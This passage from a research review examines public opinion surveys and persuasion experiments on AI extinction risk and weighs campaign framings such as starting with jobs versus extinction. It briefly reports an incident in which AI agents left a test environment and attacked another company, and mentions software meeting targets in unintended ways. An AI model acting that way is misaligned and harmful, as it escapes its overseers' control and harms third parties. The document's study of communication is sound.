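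| Rated the likelihood that AI will destroy humanity, with no time limit | Yahoo/YouGov, US, October 2025 | 53% likely |
| Rated the likelihood of extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Chose up to three causes of extinction from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% |
| Wrote down three causes of extinction without a list | Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | 9% |
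| Named their two top political issues | Jain, US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% (AI in general) |
| Chose the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 4% |

The same person could give answers at both ends of this table without changing his mind. Suppose that Owen, the illustrator, puts the chance that nuclear war eventually ends humanity at 30%, climate change at 25%, a pandemic at 20% and AI at 15%. Rethink Priorities reports that the median American in an earlier survey also gave 15% for AI, for the period up to 2100.

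The same person can seem worried or unworried about AI extinction depending on the poll question. Suppose Owen thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that AI will destroy humanity. Asked how likely this is, he chooses "somewhat likely", because "not very likely" seems wrong for that chance of everyone dying. This puts him among the 53% counted as alarmed. Asked for the three most likely causes of extinction, he picks three others, and now he seems unworried about AI. Asked to name the country's most important problem, he says the cost of living, because he has rent to pay.

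All three of Owen's answers are honest, but a campaigner who saw only the first might expect him to sign a petition tomorrow, and one who saw only the third might assume he had never heard of the danger. Owen already accepts that AI could kill everyone, but he has no reason to think about it before the rent. The quarter of voters in Jain's poll seem to be in a similar position.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

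The think tank that ran the April 2023 survey also studied why people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. It recruited 1,101 Americans online, asked them to explain their answers in their own words, and categorized the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
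| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was that other problems mattered more, which was easy to raise because the statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could reject that comparison and still want governments to act on AI. Many people brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention. Among younger respondents, 43.3% said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones.

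Only about ten of the 342 people dismissed the idea as science fiction, a reaction advocates had often worried about. Many in the "not yet" group seemed to think that if AI could not cause extinction today, nobody needed to worry about it now. They may have assumed that there would be time to react later. This objection is the most likely to have weakened, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but the study cannot show whether it has.

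Some people who trusted in human control believed that an AI can do only what its programmers tell it to, which resembles the mistaken belief that chatbots follow a prewritten script. Correcting such mistakes might not win these people over.

The researchers caution against that conclusion. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and when a survey asks for a reason they may come up with one that sounds sensible. Someone who finds the idea far-fetched might write that climate change is more urgent, but would still disagree if climate change were solved. The sample was also fairly small and young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the researchers did not weight it to match the country's population. The shares are useful for anticipating the objections a speaker will likely hear, but they are poor evidence of which reply would change anyone's mind.

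### What people searched for

Unlike survey answers, web searches show what people look up without being asked. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google search trends from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" started from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November had little effect on these searches.

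A smaller peak came in August 2025, but it coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, also rose, much more than they had after the extinction warnings of 2023.

These data have serious limits as a measure of worry. Google Trends shows a term's popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, so a line near the bottom means far fewer searches than at the peak but doesn't show how many people searched. "AI extinction" is also a phrase advocates use, and a frightened teenager is more likely to type "will AI kill us" or ask a chatbot. Worldwide figures for an English phrase are weak evidence about Americans in particular, and a search may come from someone who finds the idea ridiculous.

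Trippenbach and colleagues call the data "illustrative but limited", since searches jump with the news and do not reliably predict lasting involvement. The charts make it unlikely that the warnings of 2023 kept large numbers of people searching for the subject under that name for months afterwards, but they can't show that people were unworried.

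## Do messages about AI risk change minds?

People who read a warning about AI are usually somewhat more worried than people who did not, at least when surveyed within a few minutes of reading it. Researchers have hardly ever tested whether this holds for people who already dislike AI, which is what a campaigner facing a hostile public most needs to know.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

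Some critics think extinction warnings do damage even when people believe them, because the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics also say the distraction benefits technology companies.

The claim could be true of individuals or of institutions. Someone worried about extinction might worry less about biased hiring software, and a government busy with a summit on runaway AI might put off regulating that software.

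In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals with three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in style.

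The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, readers rated AI's capability to cause one 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. This is about equivalent to one reader in four raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose too, by 0.18 points on the same kind of scale. In the third it rose by 0.12 points, too small a change to rule out chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Without a correction, that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance.

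The second experiment is harder to reconcile with their title. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, and the result only just missed significance after the correction. The same readers rated those harms as slightly more likely, though that could easily be chance. The third experiment was larger, and each person rated every harm instead of one picked at random. Perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, well within chance. Judging by the reported p-value, that result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points, but hardly with one of 0.42.

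Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than to cause a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Bringing up extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about jobs or misinformation.

Institutions may behave differently from survey respondents because they have to choose between problems, as a regulator with forty staff must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

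*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds weaknesses. For example, critics sometimes blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. The paper accepts that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms, all of which campaigners can avoid.

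### Bad news about ordinary harms

In May 2024 a team of American researchers tested full articles rather than headlines on about 3,000 adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", another read an article of similar length on the same topics with the opposite slant, and the control group read nothing more. The negative article warned, among other things, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

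On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, and their support for developing AI further by 0.67. The positive article raised them by 0.40 and 0.24, so the negative article had two to three times the effect. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points after the negative article and did not fall after the positive one.

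These effects may be somewhat too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, each article group lost more than a third of its members, and those who stayed were more patient readers than the people in the control group.

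A single sentence of warning seems to change opinions much less. In an earlier American experiment, 55% of people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave most of their 2,142 American participants a paragraph on a narrower subject, AI and energy. The negative version said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The positive version said that AI could cut the energy use of buildings. Half of the paragraphs credited a scientist and half a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

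The negative paragraph lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the positive one raised it by 21. The control group averaged 8.5, so the negative paragraph alone turned a mildly favourable average into a clearly unfavourable one, apparently because people had no firm opinion on the subject.

Readers of the negative paragraph also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, although the paragraph was about electricity and carbon. Their views of AI's effect on their own lives and work fell by less than 6 points, and those falls disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out their statistical adjustments. People who hear one bad thing about AI seem to think worse of it in general, but that is different from believing it could escape human control.

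Policy views changed less. The negative paragraph raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on the 200-point scale, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs about the environment.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found that warning people about AI replacing workers did not change their support for policies to address it. In March 2024 they told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of replacing people in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. They gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three warnings taken together raised concern about unemployment among the 2,440 participants but did not change their support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

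UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version, and not those with nearer dates, significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it was the easiest to believe. In early 2024, a claim that AI would replace lawyers' clerks and software engineers within two years probably sounded absurd to many people, though it might not today.

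### Texts about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. It made little or no difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One excerpt suggested that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Of the 100, 97 passed a reading test, and the researchers compared their answers from before and after they read the packet.

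Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as probable if opinions changed as if they stayed the same. Readers came to see AI's overall effect on society as worse, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and their trust in safety testing fell, with a factor of 37. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change, so a huge factor can go with a modest shift.

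The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising for a packet about catastrophe. It may have made people dislike AI more without persuading many of them of the central argument, a possibility that should interest campaigners. But 97 readers may also have been too few to show a change. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves, and if the second set was harder, it could have hidden a real change.

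Earlier tests of extinction messages had the same before-and-after design. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, showed 500 American and Dutch residents news articles and videos about extinction by AI, mostly before the subject was big news. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the group repeated the test with seven new items and 350 Americans. The largest rise, 11 points, followed an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down.

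Katja Grace and Nathan Young found a much smaller rise when they ran what they call a casual little survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2024 as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Over four rounds, a total of about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again.

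In the first round, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve did not change it, although many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

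The average estimate in that round rose by "about 1.3%". Grace and Young do not say whether this means percentage points, but it almost certainly does, because they were averaging changes in answers given as percentages. The average would then have gone from 24% to a little over 25%. If they meant 1.3% of the starting figure, the rise would be only about 0.3 points.

Grace and Young showed counterarguments to only forty people, in a separate round, and did not randomly assign who saw them, so the evidence is weak. The result is still plausible, and it matters for people who come across a warning by chance, because they often find a rebuttal in the comments right below it. The Harvard audience became more worried despite hearing counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would be easy to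 test.

How people gave their answers mattered about as much as what they had read. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Estimates given with sliders changed more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem reasonable. Some of the 35% whose estimates changed in the main round may have been trying to repeat their earlier answer.

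One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about threats to humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it third most compelling, yet only two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. People may have found it a good argument about music. If so, a "compelling" rating is a poor guide to whether a text changes anyone's estimate. That casts doubt on rankings like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked people to pick the most compelling messages.

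The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. The median participant's initial estimate was 11%, so a typical participant who took the experts seriously had reason to lower it. A campaigner who wants to frighten people with a figure like that should first find out how high they already think the risk is.

### Noah Wilson's pilot

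Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that 79% of 100 Americans became more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading one of four texts for an average of three minutes, and that 81% became more supportive of regulation. His data cannot support his conclusion that public concern is highly tractable.

Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family, who presumably knew what he hoped to hear. He had no control group and did not ask anyone about their concern beforehand. He asked them afterwards whether the reading had changed it. People are bad at judging this, and the question makes the purpose of the study obvious. The possible answers were "less concerned", "no change" and three degrees of "more concerned", so someone clicking at random would have reported greater concern 60% of the time.

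Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f), which measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect on concern. He describes it as a moderate effect of reading on concern, but it would be zero if all four texts had raised concern by the same large amount. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals. With 25 readers per text, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Wilson calls his study a pilot, and the story might be worth testing again in a full experiment.

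### Do people who already dislike AI respond differently?

Most of these studies report only average effects, or split them by traits such as gender and education. An average rise of a quarter of a point could come from everyone moving a little, or from AI enthusiasts moving a lot while people who were already hostile barely moved, or the other way round.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the exception. In late 2024, the researchers gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. One version of the statement promised growth and new jobs, one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and one gave both sides. Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7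 percentage points.

The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who started out negative. This makes sense if people respond to what they have not already taken into account. Owen, the illustrator, for example, would learn nothing new from a politician who told him that AI destroys jobs.

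People who are hostile to AI may still respond to warnings about extinction. Owen has thought a great deal about his income but hardly at all about people losing control of AI, so his views on extinction may be as open to change as an enthusiast's. Ruth, the paralegal, may be less open to change, but that would be because she thinks the technology doesn't work, not because she dislikes it. Battiston and colleagues tested neither possibility, since all their statements were about the economy.

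| Study | What people read about | Comparison group | Main results split by prior view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Yes | No |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Everyday harms or benefits | Yes | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's energy use or savings | Yes | No |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | Catastrophe and other severe harms | No | No |
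| Existential Risk Observatory | Extinction | No | No |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or disempowerment | Only the music argument | No |
| Wilson | Catastrophe | No | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | Jobs and the economy | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies both tests a text about catastrophe and reports results for people who already disliked AI. Some of the researchers collected part of the data needed. Hou and colleagues asked participants about their views of AI before the reading. Brodeur and colleagues recorded how often participants used chatbots, but they used the answers to adjust the average effect instead of comparing heavy users with everyone else. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by political ideology, which is a poor substitute for attitudes toward AI because in early 2024 neither side of American politics was clearly more hostile to it.

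Such breakdowns are rare partly because they need large samples. If researchers split a sample in half and compare a text's effect in the two halves, the margin of error on the difference is about twice that on the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people. The "Doomsday" packet had too few readers (97) for such a comparison, but an experiment as large as Hoes and Gilardi's third might allow one if researchers first asked participants whether they dislike AI and, separately, how capable they think it is.

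### From the survey to ordinary life

Hou and colleagues paid their participants $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average, and excluded people who failed the reading test. Owen would see the headline between two other posts and might not finish reading, so a campaigner has to multiply the effects in these experiments by the share of people who will read the text.

Participants can also guess what result a researcher wants. Someone who reads three articles about doom and is then asked again about AI's effect on society can easily tell which answer would make the articles look effective. A control group accounts for changes caused by answering the same question twice, but not for this guessing, because only the people who read the warning have anything to guess from.

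People's actions also differ considerably from their survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that in other fields, a message's effect on attitudes has not always matched its effect on behaviour. Battiston and colleagues checked for this gap by offering participants real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% did. People who had read the optimistic or the balanced statement were about 3 percentage points less willing to sign than the control group, even though the balanced statement had made its readers more likely to want politicians to act.

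None of these studies measured participants' views on AI risk again weeks later. Brodeur and colleagues call for research on how long such effects last. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of an effect tended to persist.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system tried to change people's minds about a political issue in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the immediate effect on British adults remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people after 5 to 10 months. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

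If worry about extinction faded at the rate seen in the British experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28-point rise would shrink to about 0.11 points within a month. It could fade faster, because the British participants argued back and forth for several minutes instead of reading headlines, and those conversations were initially 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. It could also fade more slowly for someone who keeps seeing the subject in the news. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects may build up when people read about AI repeatedly, but each of these experiments exposed people to its message in a single sitting.

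## Does it help to begin with harms people already see?

Americans find messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction, but nobody has shown that worrying about their jobs leads people to worry about extinction.

Some campaigners nevertheless recommend gradual framing, which means beginning with present harms and then moving to catastrophic risk. The alternative, direct framing, is to state the extinction risk plainly at the start.

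### The argument for gradual framing

Trippenbach and colleagues make a detailed case for starting with present harms. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. When voters do not rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens.
2. Voters rank AI low, and years of extinction warnings have not changed that.
3. The warnings failed because human psychology makes them hard to take in.
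4. People already care about jobs and children, so campaigns about AI's effect on both can make AI a political priority.
5. Governments under that pressure may introduce safety testing, audits and liability rules, which would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

This plan can work even if voters never believe in the risk of extinction, as long as they demand rules that happen to reduce it. Other campaigners go further and hope that a listener who starts out worried about jobs will end up worried about extinction. A campaign could win safety testing without changing anyone's mind about extinction, so the two hopes need separate evidence.

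The claim about lobbyists is plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the cryptocurrency lobby's success in American politics, which the AI industry has begun to imitate by funding committees that help elect friendly legislators.

It is harder to show that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a protest and a petition from early 2026. Around 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February, its biggest up to then. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead.

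The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence about what to mention first. Signing a petition takes a minute, while attending a protest takes an afternoon and a train fare. The petitioners also had a realistic chance of stopping one building in their own town, whereas the protesters in London could not expect to stop AI development that day.

### What the message test measured

The main evidence for starting with jobs or children is the October 2025 MaxDiff test, in which Americans repeatedly picked the most and least compelling messages from four at a time. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

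Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

To see what last place means, suppose ten people each see the same four messages once and pick the most and least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it.

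| Message about | Times shown | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10 | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Children | 10 | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2 |
| Weapons | 10 | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 10 | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

The scores add up to zero whatever the messages say, because every "most" comes with a "least". So unless all four messages tie, at least one has to score below zero.

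The table above could have come from very different levels of persuasion. If the same people had read each message on its own, the jobs message might have persuaded eight of them to write to their representative, the children message seven, the weapons message six and the extinction message five. The numbers might also have been three, two, one and none. The extinction message could therefore score −0.4 whether it persuaded half its readers or none of them.

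Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking does not establish their conclusion that extinction messages "fail to mobilize concern or action". Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did raise concern among people who read them without competing messages. The ranking can still help a campaigner choose the subject of the only advertisement they can afford, if the messages people call compelling also raise their concern or lead them to act.

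The ranking also fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation that people respond to what is concrete and close to their own lives. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above both inequality and mental health, although few Americans have personal experience of such weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that world events had put security on people's minds. If so, a remote catastrophe can outrank an everyday problem when the news makes it seem real.

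With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a whole theme's average. A single line, in which someone says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better writing might have raised the average for existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style of the message.

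### Do people push away thoughts of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these directly for AI. One is that people avoid reminders of their own death. They base this on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. If this is right, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then make most of them dismiss the message.

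The theory's findings have been hard to replicate. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the result.

Some of the laboratories had detailed advice from the original researchers, and others worked from the published description. In a summary of *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that neither group found the effect, but they do not conclude that it never existed. The laboratories collected their data in the months around the 2016 presidential election, and at least one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study at that time.

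*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a broader review of more than 600 studies, gives the theory a little more support. It concluded that some of the effects are probably real, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. It advises anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18, which would mean that a reminder of death accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. *Registered Replication Report* describes a more successful test, in which 22 laboratories primed thoughts of death, but people can think about death without rejecting what they are reading.

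Research on frightening messages is more directly relevant than research on patriotic essays. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message or audience for which fear reliably backfired.

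The results offer some support for the idea that mentioning death puts people off. Among studies that measured the response on the same day, messages containing the word "death" still worked on average, but their average effect was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without it. The margins of error barely overlap, so the difference may well be real. However, the messages that mentioned death also dealt with different subjects and asked for different things, which could explain the difference.

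In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones. If the same is true of AI, a campaigner might gain little by going from "we could lose control of this" to "everyone could die", but would not necessarily do harm.

These studies were mostly about health, and only 13 of the samples were about the environment or society. A smoker who is frightened of cancer can stop smoking, but Owen, the illustrator, cannot stop an AI company by changing his habits, and this may be a bigger obstacle than his fear of death. Messages worked about twice as well (0.43 compared with 0.21) when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help.

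*Threatening communication*, a rival analysis, found only six studies that measured behaviour and properly varied both the threat and people's sense that they could act on it. In those six, the threat had an effect only when people felt able to act.

A campaigner can apply this advice whichever harm comes first. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once, which suggests asking Owen to write to his representative rather than to become an activist. But he also has to believe that the letter might make a difference, and he has no reason to believe that if the warning sounds hopeless.

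### Exponential growth and personal experience

People are also bad at imagining exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, even to educated readers.

Bregman's figures for AI coding tasks show how large the mistake can be. Task length grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours between 2022 and 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. Adding the same number of hours over the next four years would give tasks of about 24 hours in 2030. The trend may not continue, but another 1,440-fold increase would give tasks of 17,280 hours, more than eight years of full-time work.

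This is a good reason to explain how fast AI is improving, but a weaker reason to talk about jobs instead of extinction, because anyone who underestimates AI's progress will also underestimate the threat to jobs. A listener who assumes AI will improve at a constant rate could conclude that his own work is safe for decades.

The remaining explanation is that people respond poorly to dangers with no connection to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This is a finding about memory, and it leaves open whether people also find such information more persuasive. In the message test, people without children ranked the children theme second, so a message can appeal to people without being about their own lives.

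Nuclear war is an awkward case for this explanation because it also threatened humanity without ever having happened on that scale. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that two cities had already suffered nuclear attack and that many people still remembered the bombing of the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it suggests that a campaigner can make a catastrophe believable by pointing to a smaller event of the same kind, without starting from harms to jobs or children.

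They also mention the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They use it to explain the public reaction to the death of Adam Raine, the Californian teenager, and to recommend stories about present harms. The same tendency should help warnings about loss of control once there is a real example to describe.

### Dial tests before and after a real incident

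In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious had the chance to add such an example to a script it was already testing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The first script moved from present harms to catastrophic risk. To make the catastrophe believable, it cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

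Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident in which AI agents left a test environment and attacked another company. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened. The new script had four parts:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. The incident, as an example of an emerging problem.
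3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Rules that the government could introduce.

Engagious reports that learning about the incident had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of it before, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

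The July result is a problem for the simplest version of gradual framing. Engagious had expected talking about familiar harms to earn enough credibility to introduce the catastrophic ones. This did not work with conservatives, even though the script started with harms they already recognised. Evidence that AI could escape control seems to have been missing.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement, because Engagious changed several things at once. The August script no longer relied on the heads of AI companies, whom many people distrust, and removing them might have helped by itself. It also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make people treat an AI takeover as entertainment, but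 Engagious thinks the comparison may have given its participants a familiar point of reference.

In July, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users did not think AI was making *them* dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. A familiar harm can still fail as an opening if listeners think it happens only to other people.

The groups also heard a script in favour of rapid AI development and disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. They did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. This is encouraging for safety campaigners, but real opponents would have good reason to write a more persuasive script.

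### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

In the July groups, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
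- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

People can want most of these measures for ordinary reasons. A conservative who worries about China getting American chips has reason to support export controls even if he thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to persuade him otherwise. But the groups were not choosing whether to halt AI development, and a voter who doesn't believe in the danger might be much less willing to accept a halt.

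Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some of the men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

These tests are useful for improving a script, but they are weak evidence of how the country as a whole would react. Engagious does not say how many people took part or how much the dial readings changed. The firm set out to develop a persuasive safety message, so it also has a stake in reporting that it found one. People in focus groups hear one another's reactions, and one participant's horror can make the others more willing to express it.

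The fieldwork ended before extinction warnings became front-page news in September 2026. An incident may have shocked people partly because most of them had never heard of it. People who have since heard about it might find it less surprising, or might need less convincing.

### Building up from known facts

A warning about losing control of AI depends on at least two claims that many people doubt: that AI will become far more capable, and that its makers may be unable to control it. The phrase "begin with present harms" groups together harms that support one of these claims and harms that support neither, but the dial tests suggest distinguishing between them.

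Owen's lost commissions are evidence that AI can do skilled work, so he is already prepared to hear that it will get better. But they don't show that AI will go against people's instructions, since his publishers are getting exactly the covers they asked for. Ruth, the paralegal, has a research tool that invents court cases, though its makers surely don't want it to. She has therefore seen a small example of people failing to make AI do what they want, but would still need to be shown that AI can be powerful.

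A higher power bill isn't evidence for either claim. It makes people angry at AI companies, and they may be more receptive to a speaker who begins with it, but he will need a new argument when he turns to the risk of extinction.

Harm to children is less clear-cut. A chatbot that encourages a troubled teenager to hurt himself could show that its makers cannot reliably control it. But parents might conclude instead that the company built it to hold their children's attention and did not care about the consequences. They would then want a more responsible company, and might not doubt that such a company could control AI.

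The incident in which agents left a test environment and attacked another company supports both claims, because the attack took skill and nobody wanted it. This may be why describing the incident worked in August, when listing familiar harms had not been enough in July.

Some advocates who speak to engineers have long given similar advice. They start with failures in systems already in use, such as software that meets its target in a way nobody intended, and ask what the same failure would mean in a more powerful system. They say engineers often reach the catastrophic conclusion themselves. Other advocates say engineers agree politely and then do nothing. Both accounts are personal impressions, and engineers know much more about software failures than most people do.

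Listeners can also find the same facts reassuring, because early versions of a technology usually fail and engineers usually fix them. To answer this, a speaker has to explain why people might be unable to notice or reverse a failure in a very capable system in time. Starting from known facts makes that argument easier to introduce, but a listener who came to hear about jobs may still feel misled by it.

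### Does concern about jobs carry over to extinction?

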